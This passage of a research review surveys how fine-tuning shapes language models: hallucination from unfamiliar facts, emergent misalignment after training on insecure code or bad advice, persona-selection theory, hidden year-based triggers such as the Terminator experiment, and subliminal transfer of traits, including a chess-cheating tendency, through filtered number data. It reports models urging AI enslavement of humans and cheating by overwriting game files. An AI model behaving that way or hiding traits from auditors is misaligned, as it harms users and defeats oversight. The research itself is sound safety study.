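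As a remedy, they propose ending fine-tuning with some facts the model already knows. When known facts made up the last 20% of the training data and everything before them was unknown, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well. The remedy also helped with kinds of fact that the final examples did not cover, so it did more than refresh the model's memory of particular facts. Developers have also acted on the earlier findings. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta made sure the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models matched what the models had learned in pretraining.

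### What students of ChatGPT copied

Schulman's argument also applies when the demonstrator is another model. In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's responses, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. Schulman predicted that models trained this way would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT's answers contained facts the smaller models had never learned. Goldberg added that these models might also copy ChatGPT's refusals on questions they could have answered.

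In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined what the student models had learned. They trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best student's responses at least as good as ChatGPT's.

The students had certainly learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts where ChatGPT responded with a list, the original LLaMA model did so 13% of the time and the student 81%. A second response from ChatGPT itself contained a list 83% of the time. The share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But the students didn't acquire ChatGPT's knowledge, as their scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, show:

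| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaMA) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, a student model explained the difference between two algorithms in ChatGPT's format, with an introduction, a list and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

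The lower scores after broad imitation look like what Schulman predicted, but Gudibande and colleagues attribute them to a mismatch between chatty training data and a test that requires short answers. They did not check which of ChatGPT's facts the students already knew, so their results are consistent with both explanations. The bottom row of the table is a problem for a simple version of Schulman's argument, because training on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions raised the scores even though those answers presumably included many facts that LLaMA didn't know. The scores may have risen because the students went through their data only once. Judging by the results of Gekhman and colleagues, one pass is probably enough to learn how to retrieve known facts but not to memorize many unknown ones.

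### Did the guessing start earlier?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in which SFT plays little part. They argue that hallucinations originate in pretraining and persist because of how developers evaluate models.

The first half of their argument is a theorem. Any language model can also serve as a judge of whether a statement is valid, by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. Let $\mathrm{err}$ be the rate at which the model produces false statements. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the rate at which it misjudges statements when half are valid and half are random errors. Then

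$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

The fraction compares the number of valid statements with the number of plausible false ones. It is small for birthdays, since there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The term $\delta$ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match actual frequencies, and minimizing the log loss tends to keep it small. A model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong when it writes them itself. No pattern predicts a birthday, so a model can only memorize it. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate for such facts should be at least about as high as the share that appear only once in the training data.

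The second half concerns incentives. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". If a model is 10% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so developers who select models by their scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. With a nine-point penalty, guessing would raise a model's expected score only if it were more than 90% confident.

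Their account explains errors that models make before fine-tuning. For example, when Gekhman and colleagues asked the pretrained PaLM 2-S where a place called Benedict was, it answered "Louisiana" or "New Mexico" instead of "Hubbard County". Demonstrations with unknown facts could not have caused these errors. Their account also explains why models still guess after a great deal of reinforcement learning, since it is unclear whether the influence of such demonstrations would last that long.

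But Kalai and colleagues' account doesn't predict the main experimental results on SFT. In each study, researchers compared models that had the same pretraining and differed only in their fine-tuning examples. Benchmark incentives can't explain why a model began making mistakes about facts it used to get right, or why it guessed B or C on unfamiliar questions.

In both accounts, a learner that lacks a fact does best by spreading its probability over plausible answers, and it states whichever one it draws as confidently as its sources would. The theorem applies to any model that learns valid responses to prompts by minimizing the log loss, including one trained with SFT. The accounts differ mainly on which stage of training causes a finished assistant to guess. A developer could test this by building two assistants with the same pretraining and reinforcement learning, including facts the pretrained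 model doesn't know in the demonstrations for only one of them, and comparing how often they guess.

Guesses by finished assistants don't show how much SFT contributes to guessing, because these models have had far more than imitation training. In May 2025, for example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of one of the team. They told it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

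## The view that fine-tuning selects a character the model already had

In early 2025, researchers found that a model fine-tuned only to write computer code started praising Nazi ideology. Missing knowledge can explain why a fine-tuned model invents a birthday, but it doesn't explain this behavior. Many researchers who study such cases think the model could already behave this way before fine-tuning. A pretrained model has learned to continue text by all sorts of people and fictional characters, so it can take on many personas. On this view, SFT makes the model more likely to take on the personas that would have written the demonstrations, and their other traits then appear in answers to unrelated prompts.

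### What kind of author would write this?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of the view in *The Persona Selection Model*, and credit the basic idea to earlier writers. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same promotion, a pretrained model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. When developers turn the model into an assistant, it predicts the lines of one more character, the Assistant. To work out what a demonstration will teach, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would respond to the prompt that way. Training on the demonstration should make the Assistant more like that character.

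Bayes' rule gives a simplified version of this reasoning. If the pretrained model is a mixture of personas, each with some probability before fine-tuning, then

$$P(\text{persona}\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;P(\text{data}\mid\text{persona})\,P(\text{persona})$$

Suppose the data consist of code with hidden security flaws. A well-meaning programmer writes such code 5% of the time and a saboteur 80%, and before fine-tuning the programmer is 10,000 times as probable as the saboteur. Each flawed example multiplies the saboteur's probability relative to the programmer's by 80/5 = 16. After four examples, the saboteur is about 6.6 times as probable as the programmer.

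But someone who sabotages code and is kind and honest about everything else would write flawed code just as often as this saboteur. The data fit both equally well, as they did the library assistant's two rules, so fine-tuning doesn't change their relative probability. The prior from pretraining therefore determines which one the model favors. If people who sabotage code in the pretraining text are usually malicious in other ways too, the model should become broadly malicious.

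Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, and nobody has measured the prior probabilities. The formula is useful mainly because it separates the question of which characters fit the data from the question of which of those were more probable before fine-tuning.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

The original evidence for emergent misalignment comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), whose paper in *Nature* builds on their February 2025 preprint. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with a response that consisted of code with a security vulnerability, without any comment. The requests did not mention security. On new requests of the same kind, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

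The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rated each answer for harmfulness and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Some asserted that AIs should enslave humans, and others recommended blatantly illegal acts. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

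These rates depend heavily on the questions. As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the researchers had picked the eight questions because they produced interesting behavior. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still far too high for an assistant, but most answers were normal.

The most informative result comes from a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example to teach a security class. Neither the resulting model nor one trained on secure code showed similar misalignment. The persona view explains why changing the requests mattered. A well-meaning programmer would be as likely as a saboteur to write vulnerable code for a security class, so the examples no longer favor the saboteur.

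This control may not work in smaller models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both versions of the data. Models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, if anything the reverse of the expected order. These rates are low, and a more sensitive measurement of the first training step did find a small difference in the expected direction. Still, the best behavioral evidence that the apparent intent matters comes from larger models.

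This broad misalignment is different from a general loss of refusals. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. The effect also doesn't require a model already trained to be a safe assistant. Betley and colleagues found it in a purely pretrained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Because that model answered every question with code, they had to present the questions as part of a web application and look for hostile text inside the program, which makes the exact rates unreliable.

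Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

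### Old bird names and the Terminator

If fine-tuning selects an author, the effect should also appear with data unrelated to harm. Betley, Cocola and colleagues tested this in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), mostly with GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned it on 208 examples in which the user asks for a species of bird and the assistant answers with a name common in the 19th century but no longer in use. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of American states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

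Other datasets had similar effects. A model trained to use the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Another model was trained on 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but the model combined the facts, took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

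The model's behavior departs furthest from the demonstrations in the Terminator experiment. In the first film, set in 1984, the robot's mission is to kill, while in the sequels the same actor plays a robot with a mission to protect people. The researchers fine-tuned a model only on the later robot's benevolent goals. When the prompt said the year was 1984, the model adopted the first robot's murderous goals. The training data never mentioned that year and showed only the opposite behavior, so the link between 1984 and those goals must come from what the model had learned about the films in pretraining.

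The persona view still has to explain why the bird data didn't produce a speaker who is old-fashioned only about birds. Such a speaker would fit the 208 examples equally well, and the rule would be easy to learn because every prompt asked for a bird. Betley and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data contained many speakers from the 19th century and none who sounded Victorian only when naming birds. The narrow rule may also require larger changes to the model. They cite an experiment in which models were trained on bad medical advice. A model that gave bad advice only about medicine needed a larger change in its parameters to fit the data equally well than one that was broadly misaligned.

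These explanations came after the results, and the researchers say they have no general theory that predicts which generalization a dataset will produce. The outcome also depends partly on chance. In one experiment, a number hidden in a string of digits indicated which American president the model should imitate. Some training runs extended the pattern to presidents missing from the data and others did not, though the runs differed only in their random seeds.

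### Poems, recipes and chess games

Narrow data can also produce a useful behavior that no demonstration contains. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two pretrained 7-billion-parameter models on a single kind of task, such as writing a poem with a given title, then gave them a wide range of ordinary requests. A judge model compared their answers with those of the same pretrained model fine-tuned on LIMA's roughly 1,000 varied demonstrations. Equally good answers would win 50% of the time.

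| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Llama-2-7B, wins (%) | OLMo-7B, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Python code | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| LIMA responses without their prompts | 1,030 | 43.3 | 43.7 |

The model trained on poems gave a prose explanation when asked how the American states got their names. Only the chess models kept imitating their training data, answering almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games begin in one of a few ways.

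The last row of the table shows that the models needed to learn little about matching answers to requests. They were trained on good responses with the prompts removed, so the data contained no information about which response belonged to which request. Yet they came fairly close to models trained on the complete demonstrations. Hewitt and colleagues also compared the probabilities Llama-2-7B gave to the correct response for a request and to a response for some other request. The correct response was more probable in 80.4% of cases before any fine-tuning and in 77.4% after ordinary SFT. The pretrained model already favored the matching answer in most cases, but it gave more probability to text that was not an answer at all.

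This supports the idea that SFT brings out behavior the model already had. It doesn't show that the behavior belongs to a character. Hewitt and colleagues left Llama-2-7B as it was and multiplied its probability for each next token by a factor from three handwritten rules:

1. Make the end of the response more likely as the response gets longer.
2. Raise or lower the probability of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts, for example making "I" and "should" less likely.
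3. Make any token that has already appeared in the response less likely.

With these rules the model won 24.4% of comparisons, slightly more than after training on poems or mathematics. Three rules about word frequencies and length are hard to describe as a helpful persona. Researchers who attribute a side effect to a change of character should therefore check whether a cruder change in the output would also have produced it.

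Such a crude change less plausibly explains the answer of 38 states. Making some words more or less likely by fixed amounts might produce an old-fashioned style, but it would not make a model give the correct number of states for the 1880s. To do that, the model has to connect the date with what it knows about American history.

### Persona features inside the model

Researchers can also test the persona view inside the network, by comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on its pretraining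 data, so the features reflect distinctions that matter for predicting ordinary text.

The researchers selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most in misaligned models. They then added each one to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that made it most misaligned while leaving it coherent. The strongest, which they call the *toxic persona* feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model answer in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm and satire.

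The toxic persona feature rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned model. This is strong evidence that misaligned models rely on something pretraining had already produced. However, the method favors such findings, because an autoencoder trained on pretraining data can't easily represent anything that fine-tuning created from scratch. Marks and colleagues raise a similar concern, that the representations researchers know how to interpret may be disproportionately those left over from pretraining.

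Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while adding one of the sarcasm features did lead to factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more active sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control. No single feature reproduced the behavior of any fine-tuned model, so the training data seem to bring out a mixture of characters or traits rather than a single malicious character.

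Misalignment also disappeared quickly. After further training on 120 examples of secure code, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. This is easier to explain if the original fine-tuning mainly changed which existing behaviors the model preferred, because so little unrelated training would probably not erase a newly learned set of values.

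### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Nadaf tested more directly whether a structure that exists before fine-tuning is responsible. Before any harmful training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf reduced these differences to four main directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, so the model represented recklessness in much the same way whether the subject was medicine or code.

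Let the columns of a matrix $U$ be perpendicular directions of unit length that span this persona subspace, and let $h$ be the model's activations at some layer. The first intervention removed the subspace at three layers throughout fine-tuning on bad advice:

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

Without the intervention, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Removing the subspace during training reduced the rate to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. The second intervention added the persona direction to the original model, which had received no harmful training. As the added amount increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% through 5.6% and 19.8% to 45.4%, and nearly all the answers remained coherent. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

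The second result shows that the original model could already produce broad misalignment, and that moving its activations toward a reckless speaker is enough to bring it out. The first result is harder to interpret, because removing the subspace during training also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. The share of answers that followed the bad advice in the training data fell from 90% to zero. The model may therefore not have learned to give bad advice at all, which would have left nothing to generalize.

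Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The rest may depend on something else, or the removal may work less well at that stage. The results come from one researcher and one model. That model had already been through assistant training, so the results don't show that the subspace dates from pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite related evidence from other models. A direction that separates the Assistant from other characters also exists in the purely pretrained versions of those models, where it represents helpful, professional people.

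### How common is it, and when does it begin?

Critics of the persona view question how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure and secure code, with two random seeds for each. They tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and counted a model as misaligned only if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard with both seeds, three met it with one seed, and seven with neither.

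The two affected models were among the largest, with 671 and 235 billion parameters, and misalignment increased with size across all the models (a correlation of 0.67). This could fit the persona view, because a larger model may be better at inferring what kind of person writes such code. But the choice of data partly explains why only two models were affected. Insecure code has a weak effect on small models, while bad advice often has a strong one. Wang and colleagues mention models with as few as 14 billion parameters that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on bad advice.

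The timing of misalignment is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the view. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model repeatedly during training and found that the last version without significant misalignment had, on average, already learned 93% of the task. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment appeared only after step 8 of 40, when task performance had reached 93% of its final level. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the performance. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining.

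"Overtraining" overstates what happened here, since the models went through the data only once. But if a model learned to write insecure code by becoming a malicious character, the malice should appear at the same time as the insecure code. A delay suggests that the model first learned something narrower, which then generalized.

The delay may also come from how misalignment is measured. With 720 responses per model, a small shift can easily fail to reach statistical significance, and internal measurements pick up changes earlier than behavioral tests do. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code already made misaligned answers more probable, slightly more so than the first step on the educational version. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was noticeably more active even in models trained on only 5% bad data, although these models showed no misaligned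 behavior. So the persona may strengthen from the start but become visible only when it is strong enough to change whole answers.

Other researchers have had less success separating the task from its side effects. Betley and colleagues also saw Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct learn the task before it became misaligned, but they doubted that stopping early would help, because the model kept improving at the task after misalignment had begun. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually increased steadily as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, but none produced a model that fit the data equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

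### Is it only lost safety training?

A simpler explanation is that any fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned in its safety training. The misaligned answers would then be remnants of the pretrained model's behavior, and no character would be needed to explain them. Zhang and colleagues examined this possibility by comparing how a pretrained model and misaligned models derived from it scored on each question. The correlations were modest, about 0.3 on the two larger sets of questions. The researchers also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but the popular ones caused some too.

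Schreiber and Goldstein add that the models that behaved best before fine-tuning deteriorated most, as one would expect if fine-tuning erodes something these models had more of. They acknowledge that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

Lost safety training probably contributes to some of the measured misalignment, especially after training on human-written text that differs from the model's usual style, but it can't be the main cause of the standard results. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The pretrained Qwen model had no safety training to lose either. And if fine-tuning on any data caused the misalignment, correct advice and secure code should have had a similar effect.

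### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to the persona explanation. They argue that misalignment, like anything else a network learns, spreads to prompts that resemble the training prompts. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured the cosine distance between the model's activations before fine-tuning and its average activations for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and rated how harmful its answers were. In 12 combinations of models and datasets, prompts closer to the training data tended to receive more harmful answers, and the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73.

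This figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. The researchers first sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and averaged the scores within each group, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest, although many other layers gave similar results. The basic finding is still convincing, and it agrees with what Betley and colleagues had observed. Their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to write the answer as a Python string, which made the question look more like the training data.

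Two further experiments by Li and colleagues count against the idea of a single evil persona. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the internal direction associated with misalignment after training on bad medical advice was almost unrelated to the one after training on insecure code. Removing the medical direction from the medical model lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

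They also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only told to be evil. The fine-tuned models were more harmful on prompts close to the training data, while the instructed models showed no consistent pattern. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning does something different from switching to an evil persona. The comparison is less clear than the averages suggest, because for one of the four models, Olmo, the instruction and the fine-tuning produced nearly the same correlation with distance (−0.66 and −0.65).

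Prompt similarity can explain where a side effect will be strong but not what it will be, so it can't replace the persona explanation. The insecure and secure code datasets have the same 6,000 prompts, so every test question is equally similar to both, yet only the insecure code makes a model hostile. Similarity also doesn't explain why a model given a prompt that resembles the training data should call for human enslavement instead of writing insecure code. Something has to connect the two kinds of bad behavior, and one candidate is a character that would produce both.

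### Different data, different misbehavior

If all bad data selected the same character, models with similar overall rates of misalignment should misbehave in similar ways. Domingues and colleagues tested this with EMERGE by comparing pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates of misaligned answers on the original eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviors, on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible rate.

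Some effects also did not appear at all on the original eight questions. On average across eight open models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to these questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Training on incorrect mathematics also had no effect on these answers but raised deception by 0.31. Deception increased in every model and was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets, although it was already common before fine-tuning.

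Susceptibility ranged from almost nothing in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B and had no clear relation to size, unlike in the study by Schreiber and Goldstein. The largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion parameters, so EMERGE doesn't test the range above 200 billion where Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects. Ministral-3-14B lost some of its general ability, which may have inflated its score. Fine-tuning may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because the method changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers.

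### How much of the persona view survives

These results contradict the claim that one evil character takes over the model. Misalignment varies with the subject and format of the prompt, the kind of misbehavior depends on the fine-tuning data, and even the most affected models give many ordinary answers.

The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that pretraining links traits that occur together in people and texts, and that fine-tuning on one trait can make the linked ones more likely, especially on prompts that resemble the training data. This explains the bird-name and Terminator results better than any rival account, and it is consistent with the experiments that induced misalignment by changing a model's activations. It doesn't require a complete or consistent character. Betley and colleagues say their 19th-century persona may be a loose set of behaviors that share only a date. Marks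 and colleagues say they don't know how completely personas explain assistants' behavior.

The weaker claim is also harder to refute, because almost any side effect will seem natural once someone imagines a person who might show both the trained behavior and the side effect. Experiments that change the associations a model learns in pretraining are a better test than further examples. Marks and colleagues cite one in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better.

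The same approach could settle why training on old bird names changes the date a model assumes. An experimenter would pretrain two models on the same text, but add to one model's data many invented conversations with modern people who use old names only for birds. The experimenter would then fine-tune both models on the 208 bird names. If links learned in pretraining cause the side effect, the model trained on those conversations should use the old names and still answer that there are 50 states.

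## Does removing the examples remove the behavior?

Deleting the demonstrations that show an unwanted behavior has worked in some experiments but done almost nothing in others. Deletion should fail if the remaining data carry the behavior in a form that no reader can detect, or if they evoke a persona that already includes it. Since 2025, experimenters have tested these possibilities on traits ranging from a love of owls to a readiness to blackmail.

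### Preferences hidden in numbers

Filtering fails most completely in subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. The experimenters instruct a teacher model that it loves owls, then have it continue short sequences of numbers. For example, they give it 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and ask for up to ten more values. They discard every response that contains anything besides numbers in the requested format and fine-tune a student on the rest, without the instruction about owls. Afterwards the student often names the owl as its favorite animal and mentions owls in answers to everyday questions.

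Deleting more examples can't help, because the data already contain only numbers. The student has become more like its teacher on prompts the data don't cover.

### Why a shared starting point matters

In the original experiments, the love of owls passed between copies of the same model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, *Beyond Owls*, 2026). Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this.

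Suppose teacher and student begin with identical parameters, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta_T$. On an unrelated prompt, the teacher's outputs then change by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one gradient step toward those outputs, with squared error as the loss and a learning rate of $\eta$, its own parameters change by

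$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

The inner product of the two changes shows whether they point in similar directions:

$$\Delta_T^{\top}\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

The student's step therefore cannot point away from the teacher's, whatever the prompt. If the teacher acquired its trait through a gradient step on some loss, the student's step will, to a first approximation, lower that loss or leave it unchanged. The same argument works for the log loss, on average over the teacher's responses.

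An invented model with two parameters, both starting at zero, shows how training on numbers can transfer a preference for owls. Its output on number prompts is the first parameter plus twice the second, and its preference for owls depends only on the first. Raising the teacher's first parameter to 3 strengthens its preference for owls and also raises its output on number prompts to 3. A student with a learning rate of 0.1 takes one step toward that output, which changes its parameters to 0.3 and 0.6 and moves the first a tenth of the way to the teacher's value. If the student were a different model, in which raising the first parameter lowered the output on number prompts by the same amount, a step toward the same teacher output would change that parameter to −0.3 and weaken the student's preference for owls.

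The theorem covers a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, therefore followed a small network that recognizes handwritten digits through all of training. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra, meaningless outputs. They trained the teacher only on the ten digit outputs. They trained the student, which started from the same parameters, only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

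Across 100 runs, the student recognized 55% of digits on average, while guessing would get about 10%. In 78% of training steps, learning the extra outputs also pushed it slightly toward recognizing digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed this part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The mechanism in the theorem can therefore produce the entire effect, at least in a small network.

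### What the numbers transmit

In language models, the student may be learning a constant shift in its activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love an animal moves the teacher's activations in roughly the same direction on every prompt, and that fine-tuning moves the student's activations in a similar direction. Adding that direction to the original model reproduced much of the preference, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of it. For four of the 16 animals tested in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the direction did not produce the preference, and students did not acquire it from training on numbers.

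On this account, the direction makes the model talk more about owls, but it also has arbitrary effects specific to that model, such as making certain numbers more likely. A student that learns the direction from those numbers therefore also talks more about owls.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between trait and numbers is arbitrary or rests on associations from pretraining, such as cats having nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should blur meaningful associations, but it made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

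However, they disagree with Blank and colleagues about the students. They found the shift in activations only when they gave the teacher its preference by adding a direction, not when they used an instruction. The results may differ partly because they looked for a direction derived from questions about the animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the shift that the instruction caused.

The strength of the effect also depends on how developers train the student. Many experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favored cats. With the smallest add-on, the student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had concluded that LoRA causes the effect, but Feng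 and colleagues found that the preference also transferred when they trained all the weights on far more data.

More importantly, the LoRA paper reports that the acquired preference weakened or disappeared when the general instructions at the start of the prompt differed between fine-tuning and testing.

### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined the shared-initialization condition in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models whose pretraining they could compare in detail. Under many different settings, they trained students on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a particular animal. They trained control students on numbers from a model without that preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical size of the gain in those cases.

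| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialization, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initialization, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initialization and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

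All of these shares are well above chance, so a shared initialization is not strictly necessary. Without it, the gains were usually very small, although the largest was 61 points, between two Pythia models with different initializations and data orders. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students became worse at predicting ordinary text.

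A teacher can pass on a preference partly by using some numbers slightly too often. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. These random sequences retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. An auditor could measure such a pattern and still have no reason to connect it with an animal.

### Skills and cheating

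Traits more complex than a favorite animal can also pass from a teacher model to a student through unrelated data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in strings of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to more than 95%. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary requests, and the researchers removed everything that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student fine-tuned on the remaining answers counted 59.8% of test items correctly in the best setup. In an earlier setup, the student reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts reached 26.6%.

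In another experiment, a teacher cheated at chess against a computer opponent, for example by overwriting the file that stored the board position. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. But these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 tokens at each position, which contain much more information than the single token in an ordinary demonstration. The letter-counting students learned only from the teacher's text, so they are better evidence about SFT.

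When the data are ordinary prose, some transfer that looks hidden may come from visible clues that the filter missed. In phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday requests, and its preference can pass to a different family of models. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that people and judge models can often identify the preference by reading the filtered answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that carefully selected parts of an existing dataset also pass traits to several different models, though those models were trained on preferences between responses instead of with SFT.

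### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

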